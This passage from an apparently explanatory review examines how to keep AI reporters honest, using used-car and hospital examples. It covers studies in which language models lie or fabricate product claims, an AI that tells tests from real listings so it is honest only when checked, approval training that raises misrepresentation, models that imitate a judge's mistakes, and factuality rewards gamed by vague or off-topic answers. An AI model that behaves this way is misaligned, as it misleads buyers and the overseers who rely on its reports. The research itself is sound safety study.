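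In general, when a treatment usually fails, the hospital should never limit how strongly the inputs can indicate success, but it may want to limit how strongly they can indicate failure. A higher floor protects patients better from a harmful AI, but it also means the inputs can single out fewer patients for treatment, so the best floor depends on how cautious the hospital is. In the 40% group, a hospital that gives the worst case less than 30% of the weight should set no floor. The 25% floor is best when that weight is about 53%, and above 83% the hospital should ignore the AI.

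When a treatment usually succeeds, the limits are reversed. The hospital would treat everyone by default, so it needs the AI only to identify the patients it should not treat. It should therefore let the AI see conclusive evidence of failure but limit the evidence of success.

Fudenberg and Liang also show that the first groups to entrust to the AI are those with success rates closest to 50%. In one of their examples, the rate is 4/9 (about 44%) for patients aged 18 to 39, 70% for those aged 40 to 75 and 10% for older patients. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it stops using the AI for the oldest group when the weight on the worst case reaches about 56%, for the middle group at 71% and for the youngest at 90%. The lowest chance of success in a group can't be higher than the group's average, so a harmful AI could always find patients in the oldest group with at most a 10% chance.

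### When the AI can reconstruct its inputs

To set these limits, the hospital must know how much the inputs could reveal without knowing what they reveal. If it already knew that a positive scan meant certain success, it could treat those patients without the AI. Fudenberg and Liang mention banning some inputs, making others coarser and using privacy-preserving transformations as possible limits. But their model lets the designer choose any limits, and they leave open how to derive suitable ones from real data.

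The limits also have to hold for all the inputs together. Suppose each of two test results can lower a patient's apparent chance of success from 40% to 25%. If the tests provide independent evidence, two bad results lower it to about 14%, so inputs that each keep the chance at or above the floor can together push it below. A website that withholds the accident record has the same problem if it lets the AI see the new bumper, which by the earlier figures raises the chance of a collision from 20% to 75%. A language model may also have learned in training how such clues are related, even if the designer never provides that information.

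The harmful AI in this model is an extreme case because it aims for the worst possible outcome for the hospital. A dealer's AI aims to make a sale, not to harm the buyer. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partly aligned systems for later work.

### Hiding what the buyer wants

In the earlier example, an AI that cared twice as much about comfort as about handling always named comfort as the better of the two. The same happens if the AI earns whatever the buyer pays, and the buyer will pay twice as much for a point of comfort as for a point of handling. Naming comfort again earns the AI 5/3, and naming handling earns it 4/3.

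Now suppose the AI does not know which quality she counts double and thinks the two equally likely. Whichever quality it names, it expects

½ × 5/3 + ½ × 4/3 = 3/2.

Hiding her preferences from the AI leaves it with nothing to gain from either lying or telling the truth, so it still needs a small separate reason to be truthful, such as a slight chance that someone will test the car.

Even a little information about which attribute counts double is enough to make the AI lie again. If it thinks that comfort counts double with probability π, it gains (2π − 1)/3 more by naming comfort than by naming handling. At 51% the difference is only 0.007, but an AI with no other motive will name comfort every time. At 70% it is 0.13, so the separate reason to tell the truth would have to be worth at least that much.

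The buyer can easily reveal her preferences. If 70% of buyers first ask about the quality that matters more to them, her first question raises the AI's confidence that this quality matters more to her from 50% to 70%. Even without a question, an AI that knows 70% of all buyers put comfort first has the same reason to name comfort to a buyer it knows nothing else about. The website can keep a buyer's questions from influencing the comparison by collecting it before any buyer arrives, but the AI can still use what it knows about buyers in general.

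Hiding a buyer's preferences from the AI also makes its reports less useful. Suppose a car has 20 attributes, the listing has room for five, and the buyer cares about three. An AI that knows which three can include them all, while one that chooses at random will include 0.75 of them on average. The website could instead have the AI fill in all 20 and let a separate program that gains nothing from the sale choose which to show the buyer.

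### Taking out the reason to lie

The designer can also withhold from the AI the goals of the side it represents. *AI-LIEDAR* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models in simulated conversations. In each scenario, a model represented someone with an awkward fact to hide, such as a flaw in a product, and GPT-4o played a person who asked about it. The model's instructions contained a reason to lie, a reason not to lie and a statement that the other person did not know the fact.

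Another copy of GPT-4o classified each conversation as truthful, a partial lie (leaving something out or dodging the question) or a falsification. It agreed with the majority of three human judges 85% of the time. The researchers then removed one part of the instructions at a time, using only scenarios in which the lie would bring some concrete benefit:

| Instructions | GPT-4o: truthful | GPT-4o: falsified | Llama 3 70B: truthful | Llama 3 70B: falsified |
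|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.5% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 54.2% |
| Without the reason to lie | 70.0% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| Without the reason not to lie | 16.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Without "the other person does not know" | 48.3% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 48.3% |

Removing the reason to lie made both models much more truthful. GPT-4o had rarely falsified anything, and most of its improvement came from fewer omissions and evasions, while Llama mostly stopped making false statements. Removing the information about harm, which gave the models a reason not to lie, reduced truthfulness. A designer who strips out context indiscriminately may therefore make a model less honest.

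Even without a stated reason to lie, GPT-4o was less than fully truthful in 30% of conversations and Llama in almost half. The models may have worked out the reason for themselves. In an example from Su and colleagues, a health department's AI must answer questions about a flu shot that doesn't work. One sentence explains that mentioning only the benefits might win public support, and another sets the goal of winning support. If the explanation were deleted, a model might still infer it from the goal. That example comes from a different set of scenarios, but the same may be true of the ones in the table.

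Withholding the goal altogether would be a more thorough test, but it would make the AI less useful to the seller. When Su and colleagues instead told GPT-4o to put honesty first, its score for achieving its goal in these scenarios fell by up to 15%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the goal probably influences newer models too. In the marketplace that Yang and colleagues simulated in 2026, most models kept fabricating claims when they were asked to be honest but also ordered to win.

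### Hiding the plan for checking

The audit rules described earlier work even if the AI knows the odds of each check, as long as it does not know which check will happen. Suppose a false mileage and a hidden collision would each earn the dealer $400, the fine is $1,000, and the website checks one of the two at random. If the AI doesn't know which, each lie has an expected fine of $500, so neither is profitable. If it finds out before it writes the listing, it will always lie about the other one.

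It is less clear that the website should also hide the odds. Suppose it can check only 30% of mileages. The expected fine is $300, so an AI that knows the odds will lie, but one that guesses 50% will not. If the website instead checks 60% and the AI guesses 10%, the AI will lie when it would have told the truth had it known the odds. The odds are also hard to hide from an AI that learns from thousands of listings, because it can see how often false ones led to fines. A website whose published odds are high enough to deter lying has little to gain from hiding them.

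The designer can also mix tests with real tasks without telling the AI which are which. Fudenberg and Liang attribute this proposal to Chen et al. (2024). If a misaligned AI has an imperfect memory and the designer can run enough tests, the AI will either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid detection.

This depends heavily on the AI being unable to recognise a test. Suppose a false mileage earns $600 on a real listing, but earns nothing and always costs $1,000 on a test. If the AI can't tell them apart, the website can deter the lie by making 37.5% of listings tests. Now suppose the AI classifies both kinds correctly 90% of the time. It can report honestly when a listing looks like a test and lie when it looks real. To deter that, the website would have to make more than 84% of its listings tests, so most of the AI's work would be wasted. With fewer tests, the AI would mostly be honest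 on tests while lying on real listings.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. An AI could recognise test listings by their unusually tidy records or by cars that never sell.

Another way to limit what a model knows is to leave out the sentence saying that the other person doesn't know a fact, since a model that reads it can infer that a lie is likely to succeed. The last row of the AI-LieDar table shows that without that sentence, GPT-4o was truthful 10.8 percentage points more often and Llama 1.7 points. Each figure comes from about 120 conversations, so even the larger difference could be due to chance.

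### Withholding the results

An AI that writes car listings can't learn which false claims help sell cars if it is never told which cars sold. The designer can still tell it whether its claims were true. These two kinds of feedback are easy to separate for mileage, which the listing doesn't affect, but harder to separate when a report influences the fact it describes.

Suppose the AI forecasts whether a car will sell within a month, and buyers hurry if they think it will. If the AI publishes a probability of q, the car sells with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. The only forecast that matches its own result is 50%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the AI publishes 100%, the car sells 80% of the time, and if it publishes 0%, the car sells 20% of the time, so either forecast has an expected penalty of only 0.20. Honest forecasts minimize the expected Brier penalty only if the AI can't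 influence the outcome. Training on these sales would push the AI towards either extreme, so it could learn to overstate the chance of a sale even though nobody rewarded it for selling cars.

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to train a predictor without this kind of feedback. They call the predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in the effects of its answers. It takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed collection of data. They call an answer "honest" if it depends only on the data and assumptions, and not on its likely effects. Such an answer can still be wrong, so they are claiming honesty, not truthfulness in the sense used here.

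The first step is to label the data. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim, such as "the dealer wrote in 2025 that this car had never been in an accident". Whether the claim is true is a separate unknown, and the predictor has to estimate its probability to explain why the dealer wrote it. A buyer can therefore ask whether the car had an accident, rather than what a dealer would write about it.

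The second step is to train the predictor on this fixed collection. Training must not reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of the effects its answers would have. This rules out rewarding it for sales or picking the version that does best in use. If the developers later observe the effects of its answers, they may add them to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary facts to explain.

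Unlike the AI in *Friend or Foe*, which lacks information about its missing inputs, the predictor can forecast what will happen if someone publishes its answer. Bengio and colleagues want it to do this so that separate, audited software can block answers that would make a specified harm more likely. The same software would look for a forecast that remains correct after its release, which in the car example is 50%. The designers withhold any reward for steering events.

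They express this as a mathematical symmetry. If the starting assumptions treat two futures as interchangeable, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't push the number towards +5 without pushing it equally towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. It could still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

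### What the honesty claim assumes

Bengio and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not present a working system. Their case for honest answers assumes, among other things, that the data are reliably labelled, informative, and not selected to steer the result. They specify what the labelling must achieve but do not give a method for it.

The predictor must then find that facts explain claims better than other claims do. This seems plausible for a collision that an insurer, a mechanic and two drivers all describe, since the simplest explanation for their accounts is that the collision happened. It is less plausible for a car's comfort, which nobody measures and most dealers praise. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the predictor will understand a statement as the user means it. They say the predictor should express uncertainty or abstain when a statement is only weakly connected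 to the evidence.

Finally, training has to bring the predictor close to its target on the questions people actually ask. The argument for this is that with enough computing power, confident mistakes become rare across all questions, but the predictor could still be confidently wrong about a particular one. It might also contain knowledge that it can't express in words, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say they only partly address.

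In a separate argument, Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training accidentally producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. They group randomly initialised predictors by how well the predictors meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and neither can be calculated in practice.

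They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, however, one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of message is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. If there were a 1% chance of that belief, there would also be a 1% chance of the harm.

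The bound also offers little protection to a car buyer. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare doesn't cover a single false line about a collision, because one false line needs no coordination. For protection against that, the buyer depends on the less certain argument that the predictor is accurate.

Keeping feedback out also has drawbacks. The predictor can't learn from its users during a training run, and Bengio and colleagues say it should not start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train it from scratch. A company under commercial pressure might also let the feedback back in without noticing. Suppose it trains 20 versions on facts alone and keeps the one whose listings sell the most cars. If the versions' comfort ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and higher ratings always sell more, the chosen version will overrate comfort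 by about 0.09 on average. Choosing by sales has the same effect as rewarding exaggeration, even though no version learned from a sale.

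## Reporting rules learned from reward

Most of the results so far describe an AI that works out which report serves it best, but a trained AI may instead repeat whatever earned reward in the past or follow habits it picked up from human text. An AI that learns by trial and error can fail to settle on the report that theory predicts, and it can learn to please whoever judges its answers rather than tell the truth.

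### An adviser that learns by trial and error

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replace the calculating sender of the Crawford–Sobel model with a simple learning program. In the car example, the program keeps a table with an entry for every pairing of a comfort level and a message. Each entry estimates how well that message pays for a car of that comfort. After each listing, the program adjusts the entry it used:

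new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × payoff,

where α is a small learning rate. The program usually sends the message with the highest entry but sometimes tries another at random. Computer scientists call this method Q-learning. The buyer always knows the program's current habits, including how often it experiments. On reading a message, she estimates the average comfort of the cars that would produce it.

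Calvano and colleagues prove that if the program settles on a fixed rule, that rule is close to an equilibrium of the original game. The program can settle when it and the buyer have the same goal. In that case, with 21 comfort levels, any rule it settles on gives the buyer at least 98% of the benefit of full information, even if its messages meant nothing at the start. Suppose the program happens to say "good" slightly more often for comfortable cars. The buyer's estimate after "good" rises a little, so the program earns a higher reward for using the word for comfortable cars and does so more often.

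Experimenting also makes the program less accurate. Suppose it sends a random message 10% of the time. A buyer who reads "0.10" knows that it may be an experiment, so she estimates 0.14. A program rewarded for getting her to estimate 0.10 then does better by writing "0.05", which she reads as 0.095. It learns to exaggerate although it has no bias. No simulated run ended in full revelation, even those that started there. The program nearly always avoided this problem when the researchers very slowly reduced the randomness of its choices.

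### Why a biased learner never settles

Suppose the AI wants the buyer to overestimate comfort by 0.12. In the equilibrium described earlier, "low" covers comfort below 0.26 and "high" covers the rest, so the buyer estimates 0.13 or 0.63. The AI also has a third word, "medium", which it sends only when experimenting. In the original theory, the buyer can treat an unused word as a synonym for "high", so the AI gains nothing by using it. But this buyer knows that "medium" is equally likely to come from any car, so she estimates 0.50. For a car with a comfort of 0.38, which the AI has been calling "high", that is exactly the estimate the AI wants. Calling such a car "medium" therefore earns more reward, and the AI starts to do so.

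A simplified version shows what happens next. In each round, the AI chooses the best word for every car given the buyer's latest estimates, and she then revises them. The last column shows how much the words reduce her average squared error compared with no listing:

| Round | "Low" | "Medium" | "High" | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 0.26 | unused | 0.26 to 1 | 58% |
| 1 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 1 | 81% |
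| 2 | 0 to 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 1 | 69% |
| 4 | unused | 0 to 0.31 | 0.31 to 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.21 to 0.46 | 0 to 0.21 | 0.46 to 1 | 82% |

After round 1, the boundaries slide down because the AI gives the more flattering word to cars just below each boundary. That word then covers worse cars, so the buyer lowers her estimate for it. By round 4, the AI no longer calls any car "low". The buyer concludes that any use of "low" must be an experiment and estimates 0.50, so the AI starts using it for middling cars. "Low" now means something better than "medium", and the cycle starts again.

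Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can last if the bias b is more than half the gap between neighbouring comfort levels (0.025 with 21 levels) and the program's choices eventually become nearly free of randomness. With such a bias, every equilibrium uses the same message for some cars of different comfort. If an equilibrium leaves a message unused, the program gains by using it for cars about b below the middle of the scale. If an equilibrium uses several messages interchangeably for one group of cars, any small imbalance grows, because a message sent slightly more often for the better cars in the group raises the buyer's estimate, and the program then uses it for those cars even more. Since the program can settle only near an equilibrium and cannot stay near any of them, it never settles.

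### Why the cycles inform the buyer

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the program grouped the most comfortable cars under one or a few messages. For cars below a cut-off, the messages revealed nearly everything at any given moment, but their meanings kept shifting because the program learned to describe each comfort level with the message for a higher one. Once the lowest message fell out of use, the buyer came to read it as a sign of an average car, and the program began using it for cars near the middle. Calvano and colleagues compare this cycle to an escalator. On average, both the buyer and the program did better than in the best static equilibrium.

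A static equilibrium is less informative than a cycle because the AI must be unable to earn more reward by changing its message for any car. With a bias of 0.12, this condition allows only two words. In a cycle, the AI could always gain by changing its message for some cars, but it has not yet learned to do so. In the simplified example, it therefore uses a third word most of the time, and every round after the start removes more than 58% of the error. Inflation doesn't mislead the buyer, because she knows what each word currently means.

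The AI benefits as well. When the buyer's estimates are right on average, the AI's expected loss equals her expected squared error plus b². Anything that makes her better informed therefore lowers both by the same amount, although the AI still has an incentive to inflate each report.

The proof covers only the failure to settle. The finding that cycles are more informative than the best equilibrium comes from simulations at two levels of bias, in which the researchers measured informativeness by the two sides' payoffs.

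It also depends on how fast the buyer learns. The proofs extend to a buyer who learns faster than the program, but Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower one would get less information, because the program would adapt to her outdated reading and overshoot. In the simplified example, "low" means an average comfort of 0.01 in round 3 and 0.33 in round 5, so a buyer who kept the old meaning would badly underrate the car. A website that relied on such an AI would have to keep telling buyers what the AI's words currently meant. Meanings may drift less if some buyers take messages literally. Simulations with such buyers showed similar patterns, but the program came to use messages in their natural sense.

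The designer also has to choose how quickly to make the program's choices less random. Doing this slowly helps when interests are aligned but lowers the AI's payoff when they are not. A designer who doesn't know whether the AI is biased can't pick one speed that suits both cases.

### What language models bring from text

A language model can enter this game with habits from its earlier training. In the tests by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the usual habit was to state the true value plus the bias. To measure how much this revealed, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated what share of the uncertainty about the correct bin the message removed. A score of 1 means that the message identifies the bin, and 0 means that it says nothing about it:

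| Bias | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models' figures combine results from neutral prompts and from prompts that stressed payoff or honesty. They exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. At the largest bias, the other models conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows.

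The models don't seem to have misunderstood the game. When asked what each side wanted, the four reasoning models answered correctly in 41 of 45 cases, yet none adopted the equilibrium without a hint. People also tend to reveal more than theory predicts in laboratory versions of the game, so the models may have learned the habit from human writing. But vagueness would have cost the models money here (at a bias of 0.12, the expected loss is 0.0496 in the equilibrium and 0.0144 with full revelation), so the experiment can't separate honesty from self-interest.

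How further training on reward would change this habit probably depends on how the buyer reads the listing. If she takes the rating at face value, training would have nothing to correct. If she discounts it, training would push the rating up, and she would keep adjusting her discount in response. On a scale that stops at 1, more and more of the best cars would then get the same top rating.

### From one attribute to several

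Both of these studies concern a single attribute. Neither shows how a trained AI would report comfort, handling and mileage together.

The argument about unused messages suggests that some comparisons would also be unstable. In the earlier comparison of comfort and handling, the buyer estimates 2/3 for the attribute the AI names and 1/3 for the other. Suppose the AI's loss is smallest when both estimates are b too high, and it has a spare message that the buyer interprets as 1/2 for each attribute. If a car's comfort and handling are both 0.5, the AI's loss is 2b² with the spare message and 2b² + 1/18 with either comparison. An AI that learns from reward would therefore start using the spare message for such cars.

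Comparing the two attributes could make the report more informative. The AI has no bias about the difference between them, so it might learn finer comparisons, such as "about equal", while its language for the car's overall quality kept cycling. To establish this, researchers would have to show which comparisons persist through learning, and whether they still persist when the attributes are correlated or matter unequally to the AI.

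They would also need a different kind of learner. For one attribute with 21 levels and 21 messages, the program's table has 441 entries. Three attributes have 9,261 combinations, so a table with a message for each combination would need about 86 million entries. No program could try each entry often enough on real sales, so it would have to generalise from similar cars, but the proofs assume that it updates every entry separately. The buyer would also have to track the changing meaning of whole lists, including what the AI leaves out, which is harder than tracking messages about one attribute.

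An experiment with language models would have to test whether the offset stays constant across attributes, because a buyer can subtract a known offset from every figure but not one that moves to whichever attribute nobody checks. The experiment should also measure how much the whole list reveals, since the list could omit a collision even if each stated figure is easy to correct. Finally, it should include a buyer against whom the model gains by being vague, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues name as their next step.

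### Training on an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models to win approval for longer texts, which can cover many attributes. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 training items and another 1,024 test items. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small and open, and they were instructed to stay truthful.

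For each training item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model in one of two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, it learned to imitate the version that the majority preferred, including the reasoning that led to it. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict each simulated person's comments.

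GPT-4o then judged whether each test pitch misrepresented the product. In a check of 20 pitches, its verdicts matched human ones on 18. The results for the sales task were:

| | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama: pitches that misrepresent the product | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen: wins against the untrained model | – | 50.1% | 50.5% |
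| Llama: wins against the untrained model | – | 56.3% | 55.9% |

In relative terms, misrepresentation rose by 57% and 40% for Qwen and by 6% and 14% for Llama. But the largest increase is from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could be due to chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income, and misrepresentation again rose in all four cases, by 6% to 47%. The untrained Qwen model's rate was 0.91% in the first experiment and 1.17% in the second, so the noise is large, and the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

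The sales results are also only weak evidence of a trade-off between approval and truth. Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most but its pitches became hardly more popular, while Llama's pitches became clearly more popular with a smaller rise in misrepresentation. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results these figures come from different training methods. Llama's gain in popularity seems real, since human raters chose its pitches after training with text feedback over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

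Training on approval can lead a model to add attributes, as in one pitch for a watch case. The untrained model's pitch didn't include the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described a "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description doesn't mention silicone. The simulated buyers chose by reading the pitches, so an invented detail could make a pitch more attractive without their noticing that it was false. El and Zou suggest that real users might know more and penalise fabrication.

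Training on approval doesn't always increase falsehood. In the social media task, text feedback raised the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%, but lowered Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%.

### Learning what the judge believes

A designer could instead reward answers that an expert judges to be true. However, the AI might then learn to predict what the expert would believe. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this as part of the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a capable AI to honestly report what it knows, including facts its trainers can't observe.

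Suppose an AI sees photographs and sensor readings of used cars and reports whether each has been in a collision. A human inspector judges its answers by looking at the cars. The training set contains undamaged cars and cars with visible damage, and he is right about all of them. Later, the AI describes a car with an expert repair that the sensors reveal but he would miss:

| Car | Truth | Inspector's belief | Honest rule | Rule that imitates the inspector |
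|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged (training) | No collision | No collision | No collision | No collision |
| Visible damage (training) | Collision | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Expert repair (in use) | Collision | No collision | Collision | No collision |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and more cars of the first two kinds wouldn't distinguish between them. Friedl and colleagues give a similar example in which an engineer correctly labels simple code, and the AI later encounters code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

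Training an AI to report honestly differs from using scoring rules and payments, which reward honesty in the situation where the AI reports. Trainers want the AI to stay honest even when nobody rewards it, such as when a buyer asks a question. Good incentives during training are not enough if the AI can learn a rule other than honest reporting from them.

### The impossibility result and its assumptions

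Friedl and colleagues prove two results. The first assumes that the judge makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, as an inspector might by always missing repainted doors. Every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions then gives the judge's answer, even when it knows that answer is wrong. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the AI can't predict them.

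In the second result, the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Training may still produce an AI that imitates the judge. The proof assumes that the training method does not distinguish between AIs that perform equally well in the training situations. The honest AI and the imitator both perform perfectly there, so such a method could produce either. The result shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but doesn't give the probability of failure.

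Designers can try to avoid the second result by dropping the assumption of indifference. Real training methods probably favour some rules over others that also fit the data, and researchers could measure which ones they favour. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving the AI feedback based on its internal workings as well as its answers. Their theorem would then no longer apply, but the method would still have to favour the honest rule, and imitating the inspector might be easier to learn.

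Designers can also reduce the judge's mistakes outside training. Better instruments sometimes make a hidden fact observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope. A website could take some cars apart to look for hidden repairs and include those cars in the training data. Better instruments remove the problem only for the facts they reveal.

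Scoring a few answers reliably can work better than scoring all of them with a judge who makes predictable mistakes. Suppose the website takes apart a random 1% of cars after the AI has answered, and the inspector judges the rest by eye. If every answer counts, reporting the collision on an expertly repaired car earns a reward 1% of the time and denying it earns one 99% of the time, so the AI learns to deny it. If the website scores only the answers about cars it takes apart, reporting the collision is always the better answer.

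Several other assumptions make honesty easier to achieve, so dropping them would not help. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its trainers divide the world into the same variables, that every question has a clear meaning, and that the AI is not mistaken about what it observes. If an AI thought about cars in terms that no human uses, it could be unclear what an honest answer would be. They also assume that the judge has an accurate model of the world and errs only for lack of information.

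The first result also requires that the AI's answer affect its reward but nothing else that the reward depends on. A car listing would break this condition if it changed whether the car sold and the reward depended on the sale. Friedl and colleagues say that both results also apply to systems that only make predictions, so switching to an AI without goals of its own would not avoid them.

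## Rewarding honesty in answers with many claims

A car listing has a fixed set of attributes, but a chatbot asked "What should I know about this car?" chooses how many claims to make. It can raise its score by saying less or by changing the subject. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models with rewards designed for long factual answers. These rewards differ mainly in how much reward the model loses by leaving something out.

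### Scoring an answer claim by claim

For most of these rewards, one language model first splits the answer into short claims that each state a single fact. A search program finds documents about each claim, and another model checks whether they support it. A formula combines the results into a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

The simplest formula is *precision*, the share of claims that are true. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8, while an answer containing only "The car has four wheels" scores 1.0. An answer's expected precision is the average probability that its claims are true, so adding a claim less certain than that average lowers the expected score. A model that maximises precision should therefore make only the claim it is surest of. A separable score over a fixed list avoids this problem because the model can't shorten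 the list.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, add terms for detail and relevance. Their reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the evidence supports. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original, untrained version, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Leaving out relevance, and assuming that the checker makes no mistakes, the rewards for three answers are:

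| Answer | Precision | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 true claims, 2 false | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 true claims | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1 true claim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The researchers added the 1 in T + 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives the single-claim answer the lowest score of the three. Three safe claims still score higher than the longer answer until λ is large enough. A model that has made eight true claims and two false ones gains by adding another only if it is at least 73% sure of that claim when λ is 0, or 65% sure when λ is 0.1.

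A designer who wants the same threshold for every claim could add one point for each true claim and subtract four for each false one. A claim would then raise the expected total only if the model were more than 80% sure of it. The example answer would score 0, or 8 without its two false claims. However, the model could raise its total by adding any number of true but trivial claims.

### Accurate answers to a different question

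Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the most precise of ten sample answers to each question. The average number of supported claims in its answers fell from 23.5 to 17.5, as the argument about precision would predict. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with several versions of the reward. The averages over six benchmarks were:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
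|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When rewarded for precision alone, the model made more supported claims than the original model, but some of them had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail made this problem worse. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on both precision and detail.

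The relevance term largely solved this problem. With it in place, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones per answer, and pushed the win rate below 50%. For their main result, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues present the version that gives detail no weight.

These figures come from automatic checkers and an AI judge. The researchers did not have people verify the answers, which they say would cost about $4 per answer.

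### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward called Binary RAR ("retrieval-augmented reward"). A model compares the whole answer with documents from the web and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The example answer with two false claims gets 0, as would an answer with only one, while "I don't know" gets 1.

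On its own, this reward favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. If the model is 90% sure of each of ten independent claims, it has a 35% chance of getting them all right, compared with 90% if it makes only one. The researchers counter this with a *KL penalty*, a standard reinforcement learning penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the original model. The model can then earn the reward with the smallest penalty by dropping doubtful claims and leaving the rest of its answer unchanged.

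With Qwen3-8B, this seems to have worked. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The researchers compared Binary RAR with a reward based on VeriScore, the claim-by-claim checker that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
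|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to estimate how much people would like the answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't mention a relevance term in their VeriScore reward, so its absence may explain part of that model's drop. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, also uses both rewards as baselines. Its version of the VeriScore reward includes terms for detail and relevance.

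Most of the improvement on short questions came from declining to answer. On one benchmark of obscure facts, the trained model declined 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers made it guess every time, it did as well as before training, so it had not lost any knowledge.

The results depend on the weight of the KL penalty. In one test, a weight of 0.001 made the model write short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. But the researchers used 0.001 for their larger model and 0.003 for the smaller one, so a designer would probably have to tune the weight for each model. They also stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, which would help preserve its other skills.

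Binary RAR also penalises only contradictions. If no document mentions a car's comfort, the model can exaggerate it without penalty. However, a reward that requires support would count even an honest comfort rating as unsupported.

### A checklist of facts to include

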